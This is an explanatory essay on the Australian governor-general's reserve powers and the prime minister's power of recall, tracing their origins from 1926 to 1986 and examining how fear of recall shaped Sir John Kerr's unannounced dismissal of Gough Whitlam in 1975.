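# Reserve powers held by officials whom the government can remove

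## What is a governor-general, and who can remove one?

A governor-general represents the monarch in a country, such as Australia or New Zealand, that shares its king or queen with the United Kingdom. The monarch lives in Britain, so the governor-general performs most of the head of state's functions, such as swearing in ministers, signing bills into law and dissolving parliament before an election. Australia has had a governor-general since its six colonies federated in 1901, and Sam Mostyn has held the post since July 2024. Each Australian state also has a governor, who does similar work at state level. The term "vice-regal officer" covers both governors-general and state governors.

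Most of a governor-general's work is routine, and ministers make the decisions. But a governor-general also holds a few emergency powers, including the power to dismiss the prime minister. The prime minister can in turn have the governor-general removed by asking the monarch. When Sir John Kerr dismissed Prime Minister Gough Whitlam in November 1975, he gave no warning, partly because he feared Whitlam would have him removed first. This arrangement dates from 1930 and was an unplanned by-product of Australia's growing independence from Britain.

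### Ministers, money and the reserve powers

Under Australia's system of responsible government, ministers sit in parliament and keep office only while the lower house supports them. The Parliament of Australia's *Powers and functions of the Governor-General* lists many precedents, including Arthur Fadden's resignation as prime minister after a defeat in the House of Representatives on 3 October 1941.

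Ministers direct the governor-general through advice, which here means a formal recommendation that the monarch or governor-general must normally follow. In 1963 Prime Minister Robert Menzies advised an early election, pointing out among other things that his government had come close to defeat five times. The governor-general dissolved the House more than a year before its term was due to end.

The duty to follow advice is a convention, an unwritten rule that office-holders treat as binding but courts do not enforce. Much of the system consists of such rules. The Constitution does not mention a prime minister, and it gives the governor-general the power to choose ministers. In practice, the governor-general has always appointed them on the prime minister's recommendation, as the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion No. 1485* confirms.

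Supply is parliament's grant of the money a government needs to operate. Before agreeing to an early election, a governor-general will, where necessary, want an assurance that parliament has voted enough money to keep departments running until the new parliament meets. A government that cannot get supply will eventually be unable to pay its staff and bills, and a dispute over supply led to Whitlam's dismissal.

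Davidson (2025), in *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers*, follows the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey in defining reserve powers as residual powers that a head of state may use without ministerial advice or against it, though still subject to convention. In 1909, for example, Andrew Fisher advised an election after the House defeated his government. His cabinet argued at length in writing that any one of seven circumstances would justify a dissolution and that all seven were present. The governor-general, Lord Dudley, refused, accepted Fisher's resignation and commissioned Alfred Deakin to form a government from the existing House.

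Twomey counts three "classic" reserve powers: appointing a prime minister, dismissing one, and refusing a request to dissolve parliament. Other powers, such as refusing to sign a bill or forcing an election, are disputed, as are the proper grounds for using even the classic ones. The Parliamentary Education Office's *What are reserve powers?*, an introduction for the general public, describes the exact scope of the reserve powers as arguable.

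The Constitution is deliberately vague about these powers. Edmund Barton, who led the drafting in the 1890s, wanted Australia to leave them unwritten, as England did. He feared ridicule in London if the bill included conventions as well as law, and he also saw an advantage in flexibility. As a result, there is no agreed text on when a dismissal is proper. The governor-general has to judge, and the prime minister may well disagree.

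Davidson also notes that reserve powers may do some good even if nobody uses them, since a prime minister who knows they exist may behave more carefully. Presumably that only works if the prime minister expects the governor-general to still be in office when there is reason to use them.

### Two ways out of office

The governor-general's power to dismiss a prime minister comes from section 64 of the Constitution, under which ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General" (Parliamentary Education Office, *Chapter II*). This means that ministers have no guaranteed term and the governor-general can dismiss them at any time without stating grounds. A dismissal needs no vote, court order or permission from the monarch, so it takes effect at once.

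A dismissed prime minister also has no one to appeal to. The day after Whitlam's dismissal, the Speaker of the House wrote to the Queen asking her to restore him as prime minister. Her private secretary replied that the Constitution gave these powers to the governor-general and that it would not be proper for her to intervene.

The governor-general's own position looks similar in law. Section 2 of the *Australian Constitution* allows a governor-general to exercise the office's powers "during the Queen's pleasure". The queen was Victoria, but the phrase also covers her successors. The usual term is five years, but only by custom. Removal before then is called recall, and the section lists no grounds for it, requires no hearing and gives parliament no role.

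What differs is the number of steps. By convention the monarch acts here on the prime minister's advice, so a prime minister who wants a governor-general gone must first decide to ask and then send formal advice to the palace. The monarch must then act on it. Until that last step is complete the governor-general remains in office with every power intact, including the power under section 64 to dismiss the person who sent the advice. (Whether the monarch may delay or refuse is a disputed matter in its own right.)

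Opinions differ on whether a governor-general and a prime minister should each be able to remove the other. Peter Howell, who sat on a council that advised South Australia's government on constitutional reform, saw "great merit" in the arrangement. Howell (1996), in *The Republic*, argued that each is a check on the other, because the governor-general can dismiss a prime minister who acts illegally and the prime minister can demand the speedy removal of a governor-general who acts improperly. The Parliament of Australia's *Curiously ill-defined*, a chapter on heads of state, calls it "surely absurd" that a prime minister can effectively dismiss the one official able to dismiss him. Even so, the chapter accepts that the prime minister's power is necessary for now, because a governor-general has enormous powers on paper, and recall would be the only practical remedy if one began to use them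 without ministers' consent.

Howell's version simplifies the law. Neither section 2 nor section 64 contains his test of whether someone has acted "illegally" or "improperly". Each office-holder decides whether the other has misbehaved. If they disagree, as is likely in a crisis, the outcome depends largely on who acts first, and the governor-general has the quicker procedure.

### How the power of recall reached the prime minister

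For roughly the first 25 years after federation, this problem took a different form. British ministers advised the king on who should be governor-general, and the governor-general also acted as the British government's agent in Australia. An Australian prime minister who wanted a governor-general recalled had to persuade politicians in London, whose jobs did not depend on the outcome.

That began to change at the Imperial Conference of 1926, a meeting in London of the leaders of Britain and the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the empire. The conference's *Balfour Declaration 1926* (1926), written by a committee of the delegates, described Britain and the Dominions as equal in status. The committee concluded that a governor-general therefore represented the Crown alone and was no longer the agent of the British government. He was to hold "in all essential respects the same position"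 in his Dominion as the king held in Britain. The committee also recorded that each Dominion's government had the right to advise the Crown on its own affairs, but it made no recommendation on how to appoint a governor-general from then on.

In March 1930 the cabinet of Australia's Labor prime minister, James Scullin, proposed Sir Isaac Isaacs, a High Court judge who would be the first Australian-born governor-general. Waugh's *An Australian in the Palace of the King–Emperor* uses the royal and government archives to reconstruct the quarrel that followed. George V's private secretary described him as "horrified". The king had never met Isaacs, who was 75 and had once been a politician, and he thought any Australian would have some local bias. Scullin argued that the 1926 report already entitled him to advise the king on the appointment. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, at first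 thought it did not, and the two men agreed to wait for the Imperial Conference that October.

The 1930 conference settled how governors-general would be appointed in six short statements, recorded in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. Only the king and the Dominion concerned had an interest in the appointment. The king would act on the advice of the Dominion's own ministers, who would consult him informally before advising him formally. British ministers no longer had a part in the choice unless a Dominion wanted to use them as a go-between.

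George V could still have refused. His private secretary, Lord Stamfordham, quietly asked several people what would happen if he did. The most useful answer came from the judge Lord Macmillan, who said that Scullin might respond to a refusal by resigning and fighting an election on the issue. If Scullin then won, the Crown would face "considerable humiliation". The king decided to give way before he met Scullin. On 29 November he told Scullin that as a constitutional monarch he must accept the advice, but that he did not like the appointment. Official announcements usually described the king as "pleased" to appoint. This one stated that he had appointed Isaacs on Scullin's recommendation, and *The Times* understood from the change that the king was not pleased.

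All six of the 1930 statements concern appointment, and none mentions removal. Macmillan had already written in his memorandum to the palace that the power to advise on appointment "must presumably carry with it the power also to advise as to removal", which was one of his reasons for disliking the change. The 1926 principle that a Dominion's government advises the Crown on its own affairs supports the same conclusion. The prime minister's power of recall therefore has a respectable basis, although it rests on inference.

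The king saw the danger too, and warned Scullin at their meeting that after a change of government a new prime minister might want a new governor-general. Isaacs had the same worry. He was Chief Justice by then, having been promoted during the wait, and was giving up life tenure for a post that a future prime minister might take away. He therefore got Scullin to write him a letter in January 1931 purporting to guarantee the usual five years, so that he could do his job "without fear or favor". Waugh observes that the letter also protected Isaacs's finances, since he was giving up a judge's salary and, for the time being, his pension. The letter might have embarrassed a successor to Scullin who wanted Isaacs out, but it is hard to see how it could have prevented his removal.

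The king and Isaacs were both thinking of an incoming prime minister who removes the governor-general his predecessor chose. It is worse when a sitting prime minister seeks a recall to save his own job, and nothing in the 1930 statements prevents this. Before 1926 the power to advise a recall belonged to a minister in London, whom the governor-general could not dismiss, but after 1930 it belonged to the prime minister, whom the governor-general might have to dismiss.

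Sir William Jowitt, the British Attorney-General, had identified the weakness during the conference. He argued that because British ministers cannot alter the succession to the throne, Dominion ministers should have no right to appoint a governor-general. He lost, as was probably inevitable given how far the Dominions had already moved towards independence. But his comparison was fair, because a British prime minister cannot have the king replaced by sending a letter. The delegates of 1926 had given the governor-general the king's constitutional position, and those of 1930 let local ministers choose who held the office.

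### The states, 1930 to 1986

State governors stayed under the old system for another half-century, with British ministers advising the monarch about them, largely because the states preferred it. *Federation and State Sovereignty* (Twomey 2008) explains that the states regarded politicians in London as less interested in their affairs than the federal government in Canberra, and so more likely to be fair. Neither the king nor the British government would let state ministers advise the Crown directly. The obvious alternative was for federal ministers to give the advice, but the states did not want to become subordinate to Canberra.

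By the 1970s many Australians saw the British role as a formality, with some reason. In March 1971 the British Foreign Secretary wrote that British ministers "technically" gave the advice on state governors but in practice followed the state government's wishes (Douglas-Home, *Telegram, Douglas-Home to Johnston*, 1971).

Five years later, British ministers refused when the premier of Queensland, Joh Bjelke-Petersen, asked for a longer term for his governor, Sir Colin Hannah, who had publicly criticised the Whitlam government. According to Twomey, they had also seriously considered sacking Hannah, and held back only because Kerr had since involved himself in politics far more dramatically. Bjelke-Petersen later admitted he was surprised to learn that he had never been entitled to advise the Queen on the appointment.

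A state governor in those years had no security of tenure, as Hannah's narrow escape shows, but he had some protection from his own premier, who could not have him recalled unless British ministers agreed. The governor-general had lost the equivalent protection in 1930.

Several people tried to change the arrangement before anyone succeeded. In December 1974 Whitlam suggested to the British that the governor-general take over Britain's powers in relation to the states, and said he was happy to entrust them to Sir John Kerr. In 1979 New South Wales proposed a law requiring the Queen to follow state ministers' advice when appointing its governor, but dropped it after the Foreign Secretary threatened to have royal assent refused.

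During the 1980s negotiations, Prime Minister Bob Hawke's government offered to act as a "post-box", passing the states' recommendations on to the Queen. The proposal was dropped after Hawke's department pointed out that if Queensland chose Kerr as its next governor, Hawke, a Labor prime minister, would have to formally recommend him and defend the choice in parliament.

Palace officials were uneasy about the Queen receiving conflicting advice from federal and state ministers, but all sides eventually accepted that the states should advise her directly on state matters. The British and Australian parliaments put this into effect by passing near-identical laws, the Australia Acts of 1986. Under section 7, the premier advises the Queen on state matters, expressly including both the appointment and the removal of a governor. The 1930 statements had only implied that ministers could advise on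 removal. Since 1986 a premier has been able to seek a state governor's recall, just as a prime minister can seek a governor-general's.

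## How did fear of recall shape Kerr's conduct in 1975?

In 1975 Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate, the upper house, which can reject money bills but not introduce them. The opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, had said that he would block supply only in "reprehensible" or extraordinary circumstances. On 13 October a Melbourne newspaper published telexes showing that a minister, Rex Connor, had kept negotiating for an overseas loan after losing his authority to do so. Connor left the cabinet. Fraser treated the affair as meeting his condition, and on 15 October he announced that the opposition would block the budget. *The dismissal*, a short history by Madden and Laing from the Parliamentary Library, dates the main crisis from 16 October, with the opposition refusing supply until Whitlam agreed to an election for the House.

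The Senate deferred the budget bills rather than rejecting them, which left Fraser some room to back down. *Despatch, James to Callaghan*, a report to London by the British High Commissioner in Canberra, describes two leaders each waiting for the other to give way. Whitlam held that only the lower house could make or unmake a government, and that the governor-general had no right to act except on his advice. He intended to carry on without supply, with the banks advancing money to public servants and suppliers, until the Senate gave in. Fraser maintained that only a general election or the withdrawal of Whitlam's commission as prime minister would end the deadlock. So if Whitlam would not call an election, Fraser could get one only through Kerr.

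Much of the evidence for what Kerr was thinking comes from the Palace Letters, 212 letters between Kerr and Buckingham Palace that the National Archives of Australia released in 2020. Kerr wrote mostly to Sir Martin Charteris, the Queen's private secretary, often within a day or two of the events he described. The letters are better evidence than anyone's memoirs, but Kerr expected the Queen to read them and had good reason to present himself favourably.

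### How the fear grew

Kerr was worried about recall before the Senate had blocked anything. In mid-September he, Whitlam and Prince Charles were in Papua New Guinea for its independence celebrations, and Whitlam talked to Kerr at length about what might happen if the Senate refused supply. According to Kerr's letter to the palace of 20 September, Whitlam himself raised the possibility of dismissal. He said that Fraser would be no better off as prime minister, because he would probably need new supply bills and the House would not pass them. He then conceded that Fraser might lawfully revive the bills the House had already passed. Kerr told the palace that he had expressed no view and would keep his options open until the last moment.

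That letter does not mention recall, but Kerr had raised it with Prince Charles, who told the palace. In his letter of 2 October, Charteris acknowledged that Kerr had spoken of Whitlam advising the Queen to end Kerr's commission, and warned him that she would have to follow such advice in the end.

Kerr gave a fuller version in a journal he wrote in 1980. The historian Jenny Hocking, who went to court to have the Palace Letters released, describes it in *Why was Malcolm Fraser Hidden at Yarralumla When Sir John Kerr Dismissed Gough Whitlam?* (2017). In the journal, Kerr recalled telling the prince that Whitlam would try to remove him on hearing that Kerr was considering a dismissal. Hocking concludes that Kerr feared recall only because he was considering dismissing Whitlam.

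She may well be right, but the letters of 1975 do not quite establish it. Charteris's reply confirms that the two men discussed recall but does not mention dismissal. Kerr also foresaw another possible quarrel with Whitlam. In Port Moresby, Whitlam had raised the idea of presenting the budget bills for Kerr's signature without the Senate's agreement and asked what he would do. Kerr avoided the question. A governor-general who refused to sign might also expect to be recalled.

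On 16 October, Whitlam joked that the crisis might come down to whether he asked the Queen to recall Kerr before Kerr dismissed him. Kerr described the remark in a letter of 17 October, saying it was made before dinner "last night", according to the extract in the Bay Post's *Quotes from the Palace Letters*. (The Canberra Times puts the joke in late October, which can't be right given the date of the letter.) Kerr reported that everyone laughed, but he also wrote that Whitlam spoke "in what he would claim to have been a jocular fashion", so he evidently suspected that it was more than a joke. Even so, the same letter reported that he and Whitlam remained friendly, according to the National Archives of Australia's summary, *The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to the Queen*.

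The case of Sir Colin Hannah, the governor of Queensland, gave Kerr a more practical reason to worry. In a speech the day before, on 15 October, Hannah had accused the Whitlam government of "fumbling ineptitude", breaching the convention that vice-regal officers keep out of party politics. *Palindromic Pro-Consul Speaks Out* (1975) records that Whitlam called him "the palindromic pro-consul". Whitlam also looked for a way to punish him.

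Whitlam could not have Hannah removed as governor, because British ministers still advised the Queen on that. But Hannah also held a dormant commission, a standing appointment to serve as administrator when the governor-general was away, and the Queen could cancel it on the prime minister's advice. Whitlam advised her to do so, although his own department and the Attorney-General's had recommended against it, according to The Conversation. Kerr reported Whitlam's intention to the palace on 20 October. Whitlam's media release *Sir Colin Hannah* (1975) announced on 26 October, eleven days after the speech, that the Queen had revoked the commission. The Queensland opposition had meanwhile petitioned unsuccessfully for Hannah's removal as governor.

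The Conversation and Crikey (2020) both infer that the affair convinced Kerr that Whitlam would not hesitate to approach the palace about him. The inference is fair, but Whitlam would have had a much weaker case against Kerr than against Hannah, though legally he needed none. Hannah had openly broken a convention and Kerr had not. Whitlam later claimed that Kerr had at first offered to write to the Queen about Hannah himself. If so, Kerr saw the procedure first-hand and did not object to it.

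The revocation also affected who might replace Kerr. If the Queen recalled him, a state governor would probably take over until Whitlam found a successor. After 26 October that governor could not be Hannah, who had just attacked Whitlam in public.

Crikey reports that Kerr's letter of 20 October mentioned an article in the *Australian Financial Review* that set out several ways the crisis might go. In one of them, Whitlam had Kerr sacked before Kerr could use his reserve powers.

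### What Kerr told each leader

Kerr spoke to both leaders on 21 October. He wrote in a letter the next day that he had told Whitlam the crisis was still political and not yet constitutional, because the Senate had only deferred the budget and money had not started to run out. He also asked Whitlam for a legal opinion on a statement by Robert Ellicott, a member of Fraser's front bench, arguing that Kerr had a duty to intervene.

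This was the closest Kerr came to telling Whitlam that he was considering dismissal, and it was indirect. As he later explained to the palace, he asked whether the law *compelled* him to act as Ellicott said, not whether it allowed him to. The draft answer that the Attorney-General brought him on 6 November conceded that the reserve powers existed but expressed grave doubt that a governor-general could still use them to force an election. Kerr had already told the palace that he might not accept such a view in an extreme crisis, but his letters do not record him telling Whitlam that.

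That evening, with Whitlam's agreement, Kerr saw Fraser for more than an hour. What Kerr said about recall is in dispute. John Menadue, who headed the prime minister's department under both Whitlam and Fraser, published a file note on his website, Pearls and Irritations, in 2015 about a conversation with Fraser on 28 January 1976. According to the note, Fraser told him that Kerr had said on 21 October that he could not give Whitlam any hint of what he had in mind, because Whitlam would immediately telephone London to seek Kerr's dismissal.

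Fraser insisted that Menadue was wrong. He accepted that he had known during the crisis, from Kerr himself, that Kerr feared recall by Whitlam, but he denied that Kerr had acted improperly by telling him. Kerr's own account of the meeting doesn't mention the remark Menadue recorded, though he would hardly have reported it to the Queen. Menadue's note is early and specific, but it is second-hand, and Menadue became one of Kerr's harshest critics. If the note is accurate, Kerr had decided to stay silent three weeks before he acted, and had told the leader of the opposition, who stood to gain.

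### The decision to give no warning

On 3 November Fraser offered to drop his demand for an immediate House election if Whitlam agreed to hold one together with the next election for half the Senate, which could be as late as May or June. Whitlam refused and told Kerr that the only way to get a House election would be to dismiss him. Kerr wrote in his letter of 6 November, his last to the palace before the dismissal, that the government could probably pay most of its staff until the end of November. The first payday without supply would be 11 December. He added that an important decision "one way or the other" might be necessary that month.

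On 10 November 1975, Kerr consulted the Chief Justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, about his authority to dismiss Whitlam. By his own account, Kerr had already decided to dismiss him the next day if Whitlam and the Opposition Leader, Malcolm Fraser, failed to agree.

The deadline came from the electoral calendar. Kerr explained in his letter of 17 November that 13 December was the last practical date for an election before Christmas, and that he had to act by 11 November to meet it. Whitlam knew about the December date and had mentioned it to Kerr himself, but he had little reason to think Kerr was about to dismiss him. Kerr had told him on 21 October that two things were missing, and both were still missing on 11 November. The Senate had by then deferred the bills three times but had not rejected them, and the money had not run out.

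Whitlam had also given Kerr openings to say more. He remarked that there could be no election unless Kerr was willing "to do a Sir Philip Game", a reference to the governor who dismissed the premier of New South Wales in 1932. Kerr took this as a warning of the abuse he would suffer, and made no comment. Whitlam also said more than once that the crisis could end in "a race to the Palace". Kerr thought this was wrong but did not say so. In his view, "only he [Whitlam] had to go to the Palace", since Kerr could act directly under the Constitution.

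Both exchanges come from Kerr's letter of 20 November, nine days after the dismissal, in which he set out what he called the psychology of the situation. People were asking why he had not warned Whitlam and given him, say, 24 hours to call an election himself. Kerr wrote that he "simply could not risk the outcome for the sake of the Monarchy".

Kerr supposed that Whitlam would use the 24 hours to advise the Queen, in the strongest terms, to dismiss him immediately. If Kerr then pressed ahead, he and Whitlam would each be trying to dismiss the other, "an impossible position for The Queen". If the Queen instead acted on the advice, a new governor-general, or a state governor acting as administrator, would have to deal with "the same implacable Prime Minister" without any experience of the crisis.

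Kerr noticed that the second outcome depended on the palace complying at once. If it delayed, he wrote, he would still be in office with the same problem, "but impotent or with much more serious decisions to make".

The word "impotent" is odd, since Kerr would have kept his powers until the Queen acted, and he had just observed in the same letter that he did not need the palace. If Whitlam had asked for his recall, Kerr could have dismissed him within the hour. A warning would not have taken away Kerr's legal power, at least not straight away, and the first of his two outcomes depends on his still having it. But the Queen would then have had a prime minister's formal advice to remove Kerr, and she would have had to decide whether it still counted after Kerr had dismissed him. Kerr made sure that no such advice existed by not warning Whitlam.

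Kerr gave the palace this explanation after the event, and he had an interest in justifying his conduct. In his letters of 6 and 11 November, he did not give fear of recall as a reason for his silence. According to James's summary, he also left it out of the public statement of reasons he issued on the day of the dismissal, in which he argued from the Senate's power over supply and the duty of a prime minister who cannot obtain it.

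Kerr is unlikely to have made it up under criticism, because he had been raising the subject since September. James also wrote home that same day that Kerr "no doubt had in mind" Whitlam's remark about a race, so the story was already circulating in Canberra.

It is harder to tell whose interests Kerr was protecting. He wrote only of the monarchy and the crisis, but he was writing to a reader who cared about the monarchy. Crikey finds some worry in the October letters about losing a "plum job", and more about events getting out of control. Kerr was also under pressure from Fraser, who had told him that if he failed to act, Fraser would have to say publicly that Kerr had dealt a grave blow to the powers of the Crown. Kerr heard "an element of threat" in that too, although Fraser could only damage his reputation and, unlike Whitlam, could not remove him from office.

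### 11 November

The two leaders met that morning and again failed to agree. At ten o'clock Whitlam telephoned Government House, the governor-general's residence in Canberra, to ask for an appointment. He wanted to advise an election for half the Senate, which might have given him a temporary majority there without putting his government to a vote.

Fraser later claimed that Kerr telephoned him that morning as well. By Fraser's account, as given in a sale catalogue from the auction house Leski, Kerr asked whether Fraser, as prime minister, would get the budget passed, call an immediate election for both houses, and make no appointments or new policies before it. Fraser recalled agreeing to everything. Kerr denied this in his memoirs. Whether or not the call took place, Kerr obtained a letter from Fraser that day promising to secure supply and recommend an election.

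Kerr had arranged for Fraser to arrive after Whitlam, but Fraser came first. Hocking writes that Fraser left Parliament House at 12.35 p.m. and waited in an ante-room with Kerr's official secretary, David Smith, while his car stood out of sight. She sees this as part of a carefully managed scene. Smith (2005), in *The 1975 Dismissal*, blames a mistake by Fraser's staff. He says an aide moved the car, which was in the way of Whitlam's convoy, to a spot in full view. Smith was there, though he was also defending himself. Neither Hocking nor Smith suggests that Whitlam knew Fraser was in the building. Had he known, he might have guessed Kerr's plan while he was still prime minister.

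Hocking describes the papers lying ready, face down on the desk: a letter dismissing Whitlam, another appointing Fraser, and the statement of reasons. Kerr confirmed in a letter to the palace later that day, 11 November, that he had already signed the document ending Whitlam's commission. This left Whitlam no time to act between learning of the decision and losing office.

Whitlam reached the study at about one o'clock, carrying his written advice for a half-Senate election. By Kerr's account, before Whitlam could say anything about the election, Kerr told him that he had decided to terminate his commission. In Hocking's account, Whitlam held out his letter and Kerr refused to take it. According to Kerr, Whitlam then said, "I shall have to get in touch with the Palace immediately". Kerr replied that this would be useless because Whitlam was no longer prime minister.

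In the brief letter he handed Whitlam, *Sir John Kerr's Letter Of Dismissal*, Kerr (1975) invoked section 64 of the Constitution to end the appointments of Whitlam and all his ministers. He cited Whitlam's earlier statements that he would never resign or advise a House election. Whitlam had given those answers before he knew that he would lose his job if he refused. Kerr also wrote that he proposed to send for the leader of the opposition, Fraser, who was waiting down the corridor. Kerr wished Whitlam luck in the election and they shook hands. Fraser took the oath a few moments later.

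Whitlam went to the Lodge, the prime minister's official residence, and had lunch. He did not tell Labor's senators that Kerr had dismissed him. Smith relates that when the Senate resumed, they thought they were still in government and did not know they were voting supply to Fraser. The House then passed a motion of no confidence in Fraser and called for Whitlam's return.

The Speaker's office rang Government House to deliver the motion and, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Second Dismissal*, was told that Kerr would not be free until 4.30 p.m., more than an hour later. Before receiving the Speaker, Kerr telephoned a High Court judge, Sir Anthony Mason, then signed the supply bills and dissolved both houses. He had again acted first, this time before the House could present its motion to him.

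### Whitlam's call to London

People have argued ever since about whether Whitlam tried to telephone the palace. He disputed the words Kerr attributed to him and said he had only asked whether Kerr had consulted the palace. Nobody else was in the study, but Kerr wrote down his version the same day, which gives it some weight. Whitlam complained at a press conference that Kerr, by withdrawing his commission immediately, had prevented him from contacting the Queen. This suggests that Whitlam would have liked the chance to call, though it does not prove that he would have asked for Kerr's recall.

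Whitlam did telephone later. Charteris's letter of 17 November records a call from him at 4.15 a.m. London time, 3.15 p.m. in Canberra. Smith had given the news to one of Charteris's colleagues, but Charteris had been out and had not yet heard it. Whitlam said he was speaking as a "private citizen". He went through the day's events and argued that, now that supply had passed, he should be prime minister again and choose his own time for an election. He was calm and did not ask Charteris to approach the Queen.

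Whitlam telephoned the palace after his dismissal, as Smith says, but did not seek Kerr's recall, as Hocking says. By a quarter past three, however, he was no longer entitled to advise the Queen, so his restraint then is poor evidence of what he would have done as prime minister with a day's notice.

Kerr kept thinking about recall during the election campaign because Whitlam could advise the Queen again if he won. On 17 November, Kerr was inclined to respond to a Whitlam victory by reappointing him and, at the same time, handing him Kerr's resignation, which would already be on its way to London. Whitlam would then have no reason to "reach the Palace first". In a letter of 24 November, Kerr wrote that he was tempted to make Whitlam ask for Kerr's dismissal, so that nobody could mistake a resignation for an admission of error. Kerr would still resign before the Queen had to act.

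Both plans give some support to Kerr's claim that he wanted to spare the Queen, because both ended with him leaving office. But they were easier to make once the dismissal had succeeded. Fraser won the election in a landslide on 13 December, and Whitlam never had the chance to advise a recall.

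## Would a warning have cost Kerr his office, and did the risk justify silence?

Whitlam could ask the Queen to recall Kerr at any time, and he might well have done so if given a day's notice of his own dismissal. The Queen is much less likely to have completed the recall before Kerr could act. The risk gave Kerr a good reason to give Whitlam only short notice, but it did not justify silence.

### Charteris's letter of 2 October 1975

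Kerr learned of the palace's attitude to recall mainly from one letter. Charteris wrote it two weeks before the Senate deferred the budget, after hearing from Prince Charles that Kerr was worried. Charteris presumed that Whitlam would want to replace Kerr with "somebody more amenable to his wishes". He assured Kerr that the Queen "would take most unkindly" to advice to recall him and that there would be "considerable comings and goings". But he added that in the end she would have "no option but to follow the advice of her Prime Minister".

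He did not treat the matter as urgent. He hoped to discuss it with Kerr in November, and suggested that the more one thought about unpleasant possibilities, the less likely they were to happen, just as rain was less likely when one carried an umbrella.

Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from this. Hocking had earlier found that Kerr claimed the palace would "try to delay things" if Whitlam sought his recall, and Rodan (2020), in *Sir John's lack of candour*, thinks the letter confirms it. He argues that only an obtuse governor-general could have missed the favourable sign. Kerr now knew that he could dismiss Whitlam more easily than Whitlam could have him dismissed, so his fear of recall looks like a poor excuse for silence.

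Others think the letter pushed Kerr towards secrecy. The Oxford constitutional specialists Iain McLean and Scot Peterson count it among Charteris's "irresponsible" pieces of advice. Jon Stanford, a former official in the prime minister's department, discusses their article in *'My Viceroy'*, published in Pearls and Irritations, and takes the letter as notice to Kerr that he would have to move first. Another Pearls and Irritations essay concludes that Kerr would inevitably have decided to give no warning.

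Twomey (2020), in *Myths of the palace plot to sack Whitlam debunked*, rejects the idea that Charteris was signalling anything. She says he was describing what the palace always does when a prime minister asks it to remove a governor-general, and that the prospect of delay "gave Kerr no comfort".

Twomey's reading fits the wording best. Charteris follows his mention of the delay with a "but", and he would have stopped before it if he had wanted to tell Kerr that he had plenty of time. Whatever Charteris intended, Kerr learned from him that a recall would be slow and that it would come if Whitlam persisted. Rodan relies on the delay and Stanford on the eventual recall. The delay matters more for a governor-general who is thinking of giving a day's notice.

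### Did the Queen have to comply?

Charteris was stating the usual view. *To Dismiss, or Not to Dismiss?* (Kirkpatrick, 2019), an article on reforming New Zealand's reserve powers, cites the constitutional lawyers Alison Quentin-Baxter and Janet McLean for the convention that the monarch appoints and recalls a governor-general on the prime minister's advice. This convention follows fairly naturally from the settlement of 1930. If the monarch could refuse the advice, a hereditary ruler in Britain could overrule Australia's elected government on who held the country's highest office.

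Geoffrey Marshall, a British authority on constitutional conventions, disagreed. According to Kirkpatrick, Marshall regarded recall as a personal prerogative of the monarch, who had no duty to accept the prime minister's advice and would have to assess the consequences of refusing it. This view has some appeal, because a prime minister who asks for a recall in the middle of a crisis may be trying to escape a check on his power, and it seems odd that the monarch should have to help him.

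In practice, a monarch who weighed the consequences of refusing would usually give way, as George V did after a similar assessment over Isaacs in 1930. In 1975, if the Queen had refused to dismiss Kerr, she would have rejected the advice of a prime minister with a majority in the House during a dispute about whether that majority entitled him to govern. Refusing would have put her on Fraser's side and complying immediately would have put her on Whitlam's, so she had good reason to delay the decision for as long as possible.

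According to Twomey, the palace can object while the prime minister is still sounding it out, before there is any formal advice to refuse. If he goes ahead, it insists on written advice, sends queries, requests legal opinions and asks the governor-general to respond. Usually somebody resigns, or the quarrel ends locally, before the Queen has to act. Twomey calls this tactic "masterly inactivity". *The Veiled Sceptre*, her book on the reserve powers, more bluntly classes tactical delay as a "means of effectively refusing advice".

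The disagreement between Marshall and the orthodox view therefore matters less than it seems, at least in a short crisis. A monarch who must eventually comply but may ask questions for a fortnight has much the same power during that fortnight as one who may refuse outright. Marshall noticed that such a delay would give the governor-general a chance to dismiss the prime minister.

### How quickly could a recall have happened?

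If Kerr had warned Whitlam when they met at one o'clock on 11 November, it would have been two in the morning in London. Whitlam would have had to wake Charteris, as he did a couple of hours later anyway, and then send written advice. If the palace had asked no questions, the Queen could perhaps have ended Kerr's commission during the British working day, which was the night of 11 November in Canberra. The fastest conceivable recall would therefore have taken about half a day.

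Nothing suggests that the palace would have moved so fast. The steps Twomey lists would take days at least, since one of them is to wait for lawyers. The closest comparison from those weeks is the cancellation of Hannah's dormant commission. Six days passed between Kerr's report that Whitlam wanted it cancelled and the announcement that the Queen had cancelled it, even though it was only a standby appointment and Hannah had plainly misbehaved. Kerr was a serving governor-general who had broken no rule, and Parliament was deadlocked over supply, so a week or more seems a fair guess for his removal.

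Charteris also thought highly of Kerr. In the week before the dismissal, he wrote that Kerr was "playing the vice-regal hand with skill and wisdom", according to InDaily's *Kerr told Queen about potential for Whitlam dismissal* (2020). Hocking calls it scandalous that the Queen's private secretary was commenting on the reserve powers at all, but Charteris does not sound like someone who would have hurried Kerr out of office.

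Kerr needed only a few minutes to dismiss Whitlam, which writers on the subject sometimes overlook. Kirkpatrick repeats the claim that a governor-general who hinted at dismissal would probably face recall before he could act. He then explains why a prime minister cannot obtain a recall as easily as a governor-general can dismiss a prime minister. This explanation is much better supported than the claim about recall.

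Kerr's complaint that a delay at the palace would have left him "impotent" was wrong in law but had some merit. If Whitlam had asked for Kerr's recall and announced the request, any dismissal that followed would have looked like Kerr saving his own job. The palace would also have been asking Kerr to respond to Whitlam's complaint while he was deciding whether to dismiss Whitlam. Kerr would have kept the power to do so, but with rather less authority to use it. This was a real disadvantage of giving a warning, and it would have grown with every hour of notice.

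### Would Whitlam have asked?

The most direct threat Kerr recorded came from Geoffrey Yeend, a senior officer in the prime minister's department. Sir Anthony Mason, the High Court judge with whom Kerr privately discussed the crisis, described it in a statement that newspapers published in 2012. *Mason Disputes Details But Largely Confirms Kerr's Account Of Their Discussions* (2012) reproduces the statement in full. Mason first talked to Kerr about the reserve powers in August 1975. Shortly afterwards, he recalled, Kerr told him Yeend had said in confidence that the government planned to seek Kerr's removal if he showed any intention of dismissing Whitlam.

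Kerr's own note of the conversation is milder. According to the note, Yeend asked what would happen if Kerr considered taking action himself, and remarked that Kerr's position could be in doubt and that there could be "a race to the palace". Kerr replied, "I do not have to go to the palace". He wrote that Yeend's words "shattered" him, and that he regretted his reply because he could not tell whether Yeend was speaking for anyone else.

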